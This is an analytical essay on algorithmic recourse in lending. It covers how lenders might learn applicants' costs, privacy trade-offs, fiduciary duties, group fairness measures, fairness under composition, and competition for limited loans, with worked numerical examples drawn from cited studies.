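*From Universal to Individualized Actionability* proposes an easier way: ask the applicant which features she can change and have her rank those by difficulty. Budde, Majumdar and colleagues, who published the paper in April 2026, did not test the method on real applicants. They generated the answers at random and used partly artificial loan data, in which people can generally change four features: income, savings, and the size and length of the loan. One of their programs used the true causal equations and could recommend only profiles at least as typical as the applicant's current one.

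| Features the applicant can change | Share of applicants for whom the program found a change that would reverse the refusal |
|---|---|
| 4 | 96% |
| 3 | 80% |
| 2 | 54% |
| 1 | 22% |

A lender that asks about people's limits will therefore often find that it has no good advice to give. That is still better than sending advice the person can't follow and leaving her to blame herself. Rankings, unlike limits, did not reduce the share of applicants the program could help. But on one cost scale, the program still told 44 percent of them to change the feature they least wanted to change, compared with 61 percent when it ignored the rankings. The researchers measured only results within the loan decision.

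Beretta points out that cost functions usually stay fixed once a system is in use and can't depend on anything outside the system. Feedback from applicants could improve the weights over time, but outside circumstances are harder to include. If a lender asks the applicant how hard it would be to stay in her job, her answer will reflect the other employer's health insurance only if she thinks of it.

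### Inferring costs from what others did

A lender could instead look at what similar people have done. Madaan and Bedathur (2026), in *Follow the Herd*, published in October, assume that common moves are easy ones and set

$$\mathrm{cost}(x \mid x_{\text{prev}}) \propto -\log p(x \mid x_{\text{prev}}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that someone with features $x_{\text{prev}}$ will have features $x$ at the next step, such as a year later. If 20 percent of similar applicants get a raise within a year and 2 percent finish a degree, the costs are about 1.6 and 3.9.

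Estimating the cost of a change from how common it is could in principle capture some spillovers without any questions, because people's choices reflect what they know about their own lives. If workers who would lose a childcare subsidy at $43,000 tend to turn down extra shifts, a lender would assign extra shifts a high cost even if it had never heard of the subsidy. But the method would not help with effects that most people discover too late. How common a change is can also be a poor guide to its cost. Many people lose their jobs in a recession, but losing a job is still a hardship. And because the estimate is an average, a change that is easy for most people may be very hard for this applicant.

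Madaan and Bedathur tested their method on two synthetic datasets and a third that added invented histories to census data, so the tests involved no real person's costs. On the synthetic loan data, its recommendations had an average cost of 1.25, compared with 68.5 for the best of four other methods. They calculated these costs with a rule they wrote by hand. As printed, the rule adds 1 for each year of waiting and 1 for a change of lifestyle, but 100 for any recommendation that leaves the person's age unchanged. In their example, two of the four other methods keep the applicant's age at 29, so this penalty may explain much of the gap. The rule adds nothing for changing occupation or saving tens of thousands of dollars, and it ignores effects outside the loan.

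Ceccon, Fabris and colleagues also estimated how hard each feature is to change, in *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025). The errors in their estimates added up to only about 0.03 across all features, and their recommendations took about a fifth as much effort to follow as those of an older method. They could calculate these figures because they knew the true difficulties in their simulation, whereas a lender has no true values to check its estimates against.

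### What people do with an explanation

Choices between imagined loans don't show how people act on an explanation. Barocas and colleagues called for research on this in 2019, including records of how earlier applicants got from refusal to approval. Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos came closer to showing this with three experiments in which people had to plan, reported in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (2025).

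The participants acted as career counsellors for students whose internship applications had failed. They read the rejection letter and chose courses for the student to take before reapplying, aiming to get the student accepted in as few semesters as possible. The college's timetable limited which courses were available each semester, and the algorithm that produced the explanations had no information about it.

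In the main experiment, some letters contained a counterfactual and others contained "reason codes", which are much like principal reasons. Students were accepted about equally often with either kind of letter. But when the timetable clashed with the counterfactual's advice, the counterfactual led to later acceptances. Most people who received a counterfactual concentrated on getting the student accepted, while those who received reason codes more often also considered how soon it would happen.

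Upadhyay and colleagues then tried to improve on reason codes. Showing how much each feature had counted made no significant difference. Giving participants two counterfactuals led to more acceptances than reason codes did, but they still came later when the timetable clashed. Participants liked reason codes least, even though they did well with them.

Exact instructions seem to discourage people from using what they know about their own situation, which is a point in favour of principal reasons, even though they look vague beside a counterfactual. However, the participants were planning for fictional students, and they could see the one outside circumstance that mattered. The experiments did not cover other parts of the students' lives, and nobody in any of the studies above acted on a real refusal.

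### The autonomy paradox

Barocas and colleagues argue that a lender that tried to fit its advice to the applicant's life would face a paradox.

Explaining a lending decision is meant to respect the applicant's autonomy, her ability to direct her own life. The lender can't tell her everything, so it has to decide which features are worth mentioning. That depends on what she can change, how much effort it would take and what else it would affect, all of which vary from person to person. To find out, the lender would need to know whether she is ill, has a new baby or an ageing relative to look after, or is saving to go back to college. It could gather much of this from sources such as social media, but privacy is also part of autonomy, so doing so would reduce the autonomy the explanation was meant to respect.

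Barocas and colleagues describe the loss in terms of contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. It holds that each social setting has its own norms about who may pass on what to whom, and that a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks those norms, so information isn't simply private or public. It is normal for the applicant to tell her friends that she wants to leave her job, or to tell her doctor about her back pain, but it would be a violation if either fact reached her lender.

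Nissenbaum's theory also aims to protect social settings themselves. If lenders judged people by their friends on social media, people would hide or change their friendships to get credit, and friendship would suffer.

The argument is strongest when a lender takes information from elsewhere, and weaker when the applicant offers the facts herself to get better advice. Barocas and colleagues accept that someone who finds the full model overwhelming might prefer this, and that it could leave her with more autonomy overall. But the lender could then use the facts against her. Suppose tailored advice would save her $1,500, but to get it she mentions that she plans to study part-time, and the lender adds $40 a month to a four-year loan. She pays $1,920 more and ends up $420 worse off.

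Barocas and colleagues test the paradox by comparing the lender to a lawyer. A client tells her lawyer very private things, leaves important decisions to him and often can't understand his answers. Yet few people would say that hiring a lawyer makes her less autonomous, so giving up information and control can't be the whole problem. A lawyer, unlike a lender, has a legal duty to act in the client's interest. The client has also chosen her lawyer and can dismiss him, and he doesn't decide her case, whereas a lender, like a judge, decides the case of the person confiding in it.

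The paradox is therefore less general than it sounds. Advice that fits a person's life requires knowledge of that life, but the adviser need not be the decision maker. Barocas and colleagues themselves suggest that the answer may depend less on the quality of the explanation than on the decision maker's power and the constraints on it.

A lender can also reduce the problem by asking for less information. *Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse* (Galwaduge and Samarabandu, 2026) describes a method that requests whichever information adds most to the explanation relative to the time, effort and loss of privacy involved in providing it. On seven public datasets, the method needed substantially fewer features than earlier methods and was about as accurate. However, it chooses only among the model's inputs, so it would never lead a lender to ask about health insurance.

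### Letting the applicant choose

Sending several different explanations lets the applicant judge for herself how hard each change would be, without telling the decision maker. If each suggestion has a 30 percent chance of suiting her, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.7^3$, or 66 percent, with three suggestions and 83 percent with five. But if every suggestion requires her to stay in her present job, they will all fail if she has to leave it, and the chance stays at about 30 percent.

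Each additional explanation also reveals more of the model. In the running example, two answers from the lender's system were enough to work out the whole rule, and the same can happen with any model that adds up weighted features. Suppose an applicant falls short of the pass mark by a gap $g$, and that a change of $\delta_i$ in feature $i$ alone would close it. If the feature's weight is $w_i$, then $w_i \delta_i = g$, so for any two features

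$$\frac{w_i}{w_j} = \frac{\delta_j}{\delta_i}.$$

If a model has 20 features, an applicant who received one explanation about each could work out all the relative weights. She could also work out the pass mark, because she knows her own features. Four applicants with five explanations each could usually work out the same by pooling them. More complicated models are harder to copy, but Barocas and colleagues cite research from 2016 on reconstructing models from query results.

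Competitors could then copy the lender's model, and applicants could look for ways to raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay. Barocas and colleagues expect that firms worried about this will not give people much freedom to explore. That would also hurt applicants, who would have fewer options.

A simulator gives the applicant more freedom than a fixed list. Credit Karma, a personal finance company, has one for credit scores. If the lender offered one, though, her entries would reveal information about her. Someone who enters an income of $62,000 and zero years in the job is probably about to change employers. To protect her, the lender would have to keep these queries out of its loan decisions or let people use the simulator anonymously. Anonymous use makes it harder to limit the number of queries, which makes the model easier to copy.

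People may also give up after a few attempts. Barocas and colleagues suggest starting with a varied set of explanations, which people can then adjust.

### Independent advisers and a duty of loyalty

An independent adviser could know about the applicant's childcare subsidy, her landlord and her job offer without telling the lender. He could also compare the demands of several decision makers, notice when their advice conflicts, and ask whether she should take out the loan at all. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) points out that research on recourse usually starts after someone has fixed the goal, such as getting credit or a job.

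Venkatasubramanian and Alfano propose that representatives, such as relatives or people a court appoints, could act for someone who would struggle to act alone. They describe a hospital patient on morphine whose health insurer refuses to pay for a treatment because it is "non-routine". The patient can concentrate for only a few hours a day and could go bankrupt if the refusal stands, so family or friends should be able to challenge it. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano add that in such cases a program could calculate the effort required of the representative instead of the patient.

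Good advice costs money, though, and wealthy people already buy it. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano give the example of paying a lawyer to get rid of a parking ticket. They want advice from outside advisers to carry a clear warning, because an outsider can't promise that the lender won't change its rules. An adviser with many clients would also collect enough explanations to reconstruct a simple model, which gives lenders a reason not to cooperate.

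*Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities* (Greene, Martens and colleagues, 2023) describes a platform on which advertisers bid for space next to the explanations people receive. An employer's system might tell a rejected applicant that knowing how to program in Python would have got them an interview, and a company that sells Python courses could bid to appear beside this. Greene and colleagues think the income might persuade more firms to offer explanations. They also warn of "spam explanations", to which a firm adds unnecessary features because advertisers will pay for them. Even without false or unnecessary features, a platform would earn more from "take a course" than from "wait six months", because few advertisers would pay to appear beside advice to wait.

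To prevent this kind of self-dealing, Barocas and colleagues suggest exploring a fiduciary duty, the legal obligation that requires lawyers to act in their clients' interests. They think such a duty is especially justified here because people may be unable to work out a sensible plan from any explanation of a complex model, and the organisation explaining it may profit if they follow a particular plan.

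Suppose the applicant wants to borrow $10,000 for a year. Earning $5,000 more would qualify her for a loan at 18 percent, while paying off a credit card would qualify her for one at 9 percent. The lender could tell her only about the income without saying anything false. If she follows that advice, she pays $900 more in interest than she would at 9 percent, and she may never learn that a cheaper loan was possible. A duty to act in her interest would require the lender to tell her about the card.

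But a lender can owe the applicant a duty of loyalty without knowing what her interests are. Taking that duty seriously would give the lender a new reason to ask about her health and family, which leads back to the paradox. The duty would also conflict with the fiduciary duty that the lender's officers already owe to shareholders. Complete loyalty to the applicant might mean sending her to a cheaper competitor, as a good independent adviser would.

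The lender could more easily meet a narrower duty, which is to avoid choosing an explanation because it is more profitable. Barocas and colleagues say that decision makers should at least disclose their method for generating explanations, and that the law should require this. An auditor could then take refused applicants for whom both the statement about income and the one about the card were true, and check whether the lender mentioned income more often than its stated method would. The auditor would need the lender's records, but no information about anyone's health, family or plans.

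## What makes an explanation fair when features matter in several parts of life

An auditor with a lender's records could also compare how the lender explains refusals to different groups. Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Recourse for All*, imagine a model that refuses loans to two people with similar finances. One hears that a salary 10,000 higher would have been enough, while the other hears about adding a co-signer and improving a credit score, but nothing about salary. They take the difference as a sign of bias. But both explanations could be true, so whether they are unfair depends on what fairness requires of an explanation.

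Fairness could mean that every refused applicant gets an equally accurate and complete account of the decision. It could mean that acting on an explanation is no harder for one group than for another. Or it could mean that nobody who follows an explanation ends up worse off overall.

Equal truthfulness fits both the decision-only view, which requires true statements about the model, and the understanding-first view, which also requires the main reason. A lender can violate equal truthfulness even if it applies the same policy to everyone. For example, if it never mentions features that people can't change, applicants refused mainly because of their debts learn the main reason, but the 65-year-old in the earlier example does not.

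The causal view helps measure burdens, because the effort needed to win approval depends on how an action changes a person's other features. It doesn't by itself imply that burdens should be equal. The whole-life view also counts harms outside the decision, and it is the only one of the four views that directly supports a ban on harmful advice.

These aims can conflict. If a lender left income off an applicant's notice to protect her childcare subsidy, it would spare her a harm but tell her less than it told others. Equalising burdens can also make explanations less truthful. Suppose the easiest route to approval costs the average refused man $1,000 and the average refused woman $2,000. The lender could close the gap by telling men only about a route that costs $2,000. In *Equalizing Recourse Across Groups*, Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues (2019) reject equalising costs through the choice of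 recommendations, because people have a right to take whichever route costs them least. They change the model instead.

Equal burdens can be harmful too. If every route to approval cost everyone $5,000 and the loan was worth $4,000, the burdens would be equal, but everyone who followed the advice would lose $1,000.

### Comparing distances to approval

A model that leaves out a protected trait can still burden groups unequally. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018) describes a test of a model that did not use gender, on data about 1,000 German loan customers. Even among men and women with the same real outcome and similar predicted risk, how much they would have to change to win approval could differ.

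Gupta and colleagues turned this kind of difference into something a lender can reduce. They define a refused person's recourse $r(x)$ as the distance from her features $x$ to the nearest point that the model would approve. The unfairness of the model is then the gap between two groups' averages,

$$\Delta = \left|\, \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{x \in G_1} r(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_2}\sum_{x \in G_2} r(x) \,\right|,$$

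where $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the refused members of each group and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are their numbers. During training, their method penalises this gap as well as wrong predictions, which shifts the decision boundary towards the group that is further away.

Gupta and colleagues tested it on three credit datasets and one about reoffending. With straight decision boundaries, the gap on new data shrank by 0 to 29 percent, depending on the dataset. With curved boundaries, which are easier to bend towards one group, it shrank by 23 to 55 percent. Accuracy fell by no more than 1 percent. The improvements were usually much larger on the training data, so a lender that checked only those data would overestimate its success. The experiments also treated every feature as equally hard to change, so they equalised distance rather than actual effort.

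von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, show that perfectly accurate predictions can leave such a gap. Put into dollars, their example is a lender that approves anyone who earns at least $50,000. Incomes in two groups follow bell curves centred on $50,000, with a standard deviation of $10,000 in one group and $20,000 in the other. The lender approves half of each group and makes no mistakes. Yet refused applicants fall short by about $8,000 on average in the first group and $16,000 in the second.

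Their own criteria replace distance with the cost of the cheapest action in a causal model, so that a raise which also increases someone's savings gets credit for both effects. One criterion compares group averages. The other compares each person with herself as a member of another group:

$$\Delta_{\text{ind}} = \max_{v,\,a}\, \left|\, r(v) - r(v_a) \,\right|.$$

Now $r(v)$ is the cost of that cheapest action for a person with features $v$, and $v_a$ denotes the features she would have had in group $a$. The group averages can match while this individual measure is as bad as possible. For example, a rule could approve half of the men and half of the women, so that the averages are identical, even though every person would have received the opposite decision if their sex had been different.

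The individual criterion requires knowing what else would be different about a person if their sex or nationality were different, and Kasirzadeh and Smart doubt anyone can know this for race. A lender can guarantee that the criterion is met by using only features that the protected trait does not affect, as long as the available actions and the effort they take don't depend on the trait either. But in simulations by von Kügelgen and colleagues, this cut accuracy from roughly 90 percent to between 58 and 67 percent. Another method kept the accuracy, but it used the true values of background factors that a real lender can't observe.

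They also examined census data on more than 45,000 people, using a model that predicts income and a causal diagram from earlier research. The largest individual difference was for an older woman from outside the United States who worked 25 hours a week in sales. The lowest-cost action found for her was to work 92 hours a week, at a cost of 67. If she had been an American man, the lowest-cost action would have been to get a professional degree and a private-sector job, at a cost of 5.5.

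The 67 is the number of extra hours per week. On this scale, one more hour of work counts about as much as one more level of education, so the figures show that the advice differs but don't measure the difference in hardship. Working 92 hours a week would also clearly damage the rest of her life, which the 67 doesn't include.

Bell, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) add time to the comparison in *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity*. They propose measuring how much effort and time each success takes, often over repeated attempts. A group that waits longer is more exposed to changes in the model. Their simulations show how much effort it takes to make up for a worse starting point, and they suggest that decision makers reward effort directly.

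### Equal success and equal choice

Ezzeddine and colleagues leave the model alone and look for a fair set of recommendations. Their program proposes up to five changes, such as a fixed increase in income, that refused people in both groups can use. They define fairness in several ways:

- **Individual equal effectiveness:** each person picks whichever change works at the shortest distance, and similar shares of both groups succeed.
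- **Group equal effectiveness:** everyone makes the same change, and similar shares succeed.
- **Equal choice of recourse:** both groups have the same number of changes that work for a large share of their members, set at 60 percent in the experiments.
- **Hybrid fairness:** the individual criterion and equal choice hold together.

Each model was first trained to treat the two groups similarly, to avoid "fairwashing" (using fair-looking explanations to hide that a model is unfair). The table gives the percentage of each group for whom the recommendations worked.

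| Data (groups compared) | Individual | Group | Equal choice | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes (race) | 100 and 100 | 100 and 100 | 97.5 and 98.5 | 99 and 100 |
| Criminal-justice risk scores (gender) | 98 and 94 | 98 and 94 | 98 and 92 | 98 and 92 |
| Alzheimer's disease (gender) | 87 and 83 | 76 and 79 | 61.6 and 61.1 | 85 and 86 |

The gaps were small, although one reached 11 points when the researchers divided the Alzheimer's data into clusters of similar people. Both groups always had the same number of usable changes. The hybrid criterion generally did better than equal choice alone on the Alzheimer's data, so combining individual and group fairness didn't have to make the recommendations less successful.

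But success here means only that the model's prediction changed, so two groups can have equal access to recommendations that help neither of them. In the criminal-justice data, one of the two supposedly changeable features was age at latest arrest, which a person can change only by being arrested again. In the Alzheimer's data, the changeable features were scores for mental state and daily functioning. These scores are signs of the disease, and a patient who practised for the test might raise her score without becoming healthier.

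### The same advice at different prices

Suppose a lender refuses 100 people in each of two groups and truthfully tells all of them that one more year in their job would have got them approved. The explanations are fair by the measures above, because everyone is the same distance from approval, everyone would be approved if they stayed the extra year, and that year changes the other features the lender uses in the same way for both groups.

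Staying costs most of these people nothing, but some would lose $14,000 by turning down an offer like the one in the earlier example, with better pay and health cover. Of those who would lose money, 10 are in the first group and 40 are in the second. If the loan is worth $4,000 to everyone and they all stay, the groups fare very differently.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to approval | one year | one year |
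| People who lose $14,000 by staying | 10 | 40 |
| Average burden | $1,400 | $5,600 |
| Average result after getting the loan | $2,600 better off | $1,600 worse off |

The formulas could account for this. If $r$ were each person's true cost, the gap under Gupta and colleagues' measure would be $4,200. But the lender would need to know about the job offers, and the earlier evidence on learning people's costs gives little reason to expect that it would know.

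Equalising the groups' average burdens still wouldn't prevent harm. If 25 people in each group had such an offer, the average burden would be $3,500 in both, less than the loan is worth. Both groups would gain on average, but those 50 people would each be $10,000 worse off.

### Fair decisions that combine badly

Could an auditor avoid the problem by checking the lender, the landlord and the insurer separately? Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, prove that decision systems can each be fair in isolation and unfair together. They use a definition called individual fairness, under which two people who are similar for some purpose must have similar chances of a good result. If $p_u$ and $p_v$ are the chances of two people $u$ and $v$, and $D(u,v)$ measures how much they differ in relevant ways, the rule is

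$$|p_u - p_v| \le D(u,v).$$

Their main example is a website with space for one advertisement. Two women are equally qualified for a job, so the job advertiser bids for each of them half the time. One has just had a baby and is much more likely to order groceries. A grocery firm bids for her 80 percent of the time and for the other woman 20 percent of the time, and whenever it bids, it outbids the job advertiser. Although each advertiser followed the rule for its own purpose, the new mother has a $0.2 \times 0.5$, or 10 percent, chance of seeing the job advertisement, while the other woman has a $0.8 \times 0.5$, or 40 percent, chance.

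Unfairness can also arise when several organisations make the same kind of decision. Suppose two students differ in ability by 0.1, and each of five colleges independently admits one with a chance of 20 percent and the other with a chance of 10 percent. Their chances of getting into at least one college are 67 and 41 percent, a gap of 26 points where the rule allows 10. The gap nearly closes if both apply to fifty colleges, but few students apply to that many.

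These theorems concern the chances of getting a good decision, so they don't apply directly to explanations. Explanations that are equally truthful, at least in the sense of accuracy, remain so when combined, because two true letters are still true when someone reads them together. Equal average burdens also stay equal if they simply add up, but they may not when one change serves two purposes or two changes interfere with each other.

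Suppose a lender and a landlord both reject applicants from the same two groups, and following either one's advice costs members of each group $2,500 on average. Both organisations tell members of the first group to earn more, so a single raise satisfies both. The lender tells members of the second group to pay off a credit card, while the landlord tells them to earn more. The second group therefore has to spend an average of $5,000 per person, twice as much as the first, even though each organisation would pass a fairness audit of its own advice.

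Dwork and Ilvento's warning about averages is easier to apply here. In their example, the job advertiser notices that too few women see its advertisement and bids more for women. It reaches more women who aren't new mothers, but its competitor still outbids it for new mothers. The average for women then looks right even though new mothers are still excluded. A lender that equalised burdens between men and women could similarly miss people who care for small children, and it may not be able to identify them from its records.

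A website can keep two advertisers fair by choosing one at random and letting only that one decide whether to show its advertisement, though it then shows fewer advertisements. This is the simplest remedy, but it doesn't work for an applicant who needs both a loan and a flat, because the applicant can't drop one of them at random.

### Advice that asks too much

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano worry about how a very demanding recommendation affects someone who can't follow it. They give the example of a would-be pilot with poor eyesight, whose only way to qualify is risky eye surgery. Offering this as a route to success suggests that people who decline have only themselves to blame. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano cite research by Case and Deaton linking despair among middle-aged white Americans to overdoses, suicide and alcoholism. This research is a reason to take self-blame seriously, but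 it doesn't show how much a letter from a lender would add to it.

The proposed remedy is the cap on costs described earlier. The cap adds a warning to a burdensome recommendation instead of withholding it, so it serves both equal truthfulness and the ban on harmful advice. Someone may still ignore the warning and be harmed.

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano add that a high number of people reaching the cap points to problems that individuals can't solve. In the example of the two groups, a cap of $4,000 would produce 10 warnings in one group and 40 in the other, which would show the unequal burden. But a lender that measured cost by distance would send either no warnings or 200.

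They also consider the complaint that recourse gives people yet another task, and that those who need it most have the least time, energy, money and social connections. They reply that recourse already exists and that wealthy and well-connected people have most of it. For example, a powerful parent can get a child into a prestigious university on a sham athletic scholarship. Spreading recourse more widely would reduce that advantage, and a society can tackle insecurity directly at the same time. This justifies offering recourse, but it doesn't make a burdensome recommendation easier to follow, so the cap is still necessary.

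### Whether a lender must answer for inequality elsewhere

A lender could object that it did not create the difference between the two groups. Perhaps the second group has worse health cover because of the employers in its area. If the lender must change its model to equalise burdens, it pays for a problem that others caused. Von Kügelgen and colleagues acknowledge that this approach puts the cost on the lender, which may have to offer credit cards to people it would otherwise refuse.

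They also show that changing the model can be futile. In the example with two spreads of income, recourse would be perfectly equal only if the model approved everybody or nobody. They suggest that society could act instead, for instance through subsidies. In dollars, the most effective version of one such scheme pays $15,000 to everyone in the more spread-out group who is more than $15,000 short of the threshold. By the figures above, this would cut the gap in average shortfall from about $8,000 to about $1,200 and would cost roughly $3,400 per member of that group. The recipients would be closer to qualifying for credit but would still fall short.

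Gupta and colleagues reject the related complaint that equalising recourse lowers the standard for disadvantaged people, because people who make it assume the original standard was correct. This is a fair challenge to a lender that can't show why years in a job should count so much, but it is weaker against a lender whose rule predicts repayment well for both groups.

A better reply is that the lender isn't responsible for the job offers or the health cover, but it is responsible for choosing which of many true statements to put in the letter. Suppose a second route to approval would cost anyone $2,500 and leave them free to change jobs. If the lender mentions both routes to all 200 people, those who would lose by staying in their jobs can take the second. The average burden falls from $1,400 to $250 in the first group and from $5,600 to $1,000 in the second, and nobody who gets the loan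 is worse off. The lender doesn't have to find out who has a job offer or change its standards. This duty is modest, and it doesn't apply when staying in the job is the only route. Any remaining complaint is then about the rule itself, and better advice would only draw attention away from it.

The lender is also harder to regard as a bystander because it has its own interests. *Incentives to Offer Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) analyses a decision maker that offers recourse only when doing so serves its own aims, and finds that this can leave applicants worse off. Once the decision maker can ask for improvements, it may demand them from people it would otherwise have accepted without changes. If improvement becomes more productive, the decision maker may also set stricter terms for people who already had an offer.

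### When applicants compete for the same places

So far, we have assumed that one applicant's success does not reduce another's chances. Now suppose a lender has money for only 100 loans a year and gives them to the highest scorers. This year the lowest successful score was 60, so the lender tells 50 refused applicants that 60 points would have been enough. Next year all 50 return with exactly 60 points, alongside 100 other applicants who all score more. The lender refuses the 50 again, although its scoring rule has not changed and what it told them was true.

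Competition can therefore make worthwhile advice harmful. If reaching 60 points costs $2,500 and the loan is worth $4,000, an applicant should try only if her chance of getting the loan is above 62.5 percent. With a 50 percent chance, people who follow the advice lose $500 on average.

Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, proposes choosing who receives a recommendation and what score it tells them to aim for, while accounting for how their efforts will raise the threshold. In experiments, personal targets could make the advice more reliable, but following it then took more effort. A common target generally balanced reliability and effort better, unless the advice had to be very reliable. Personal targets also raise a question of equal truthfulness, since two people with the same score might be given different targets, or one of them might receive no recommendation.

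Khotanlou and colleagues studied the same scarcity across several lenders. In their larger experiments, 15 lenders had all refused the same 200 applicants and had 200 places between them. They gave each match a value that falls as the effort required of the applicant rises. Because the easiest lenders for many applicants were full, the best possible matching achieved only 84 percent of the ideal total on credit data and 83 percent on reoffending data. Moving places between lenders, without adding any, closed the gap.

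Maximising the total value favours people who can qualify easily, so the highest total is not necessarily the fairest result. When Khotanlou and colleagues gave more weight to applicants with the worst matches, the total value on the reoffending data fell by 3.4 percent, while the value of the worst match doubled from about 0.06 to 0.12. On their exponential scale, this means the effort required of the worst-placed applicant fell by about a quarter. They also cite a 2025 study by Perello and others, which found that ordinary recourse methods can cause discrimination under such constraints even when the models are unbiased.

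No central planner matches real borrowers to lenders. But a lender with a fixed number of loans to offer knows how many people it has given the same advice, and could tell each of them that number along with the score.
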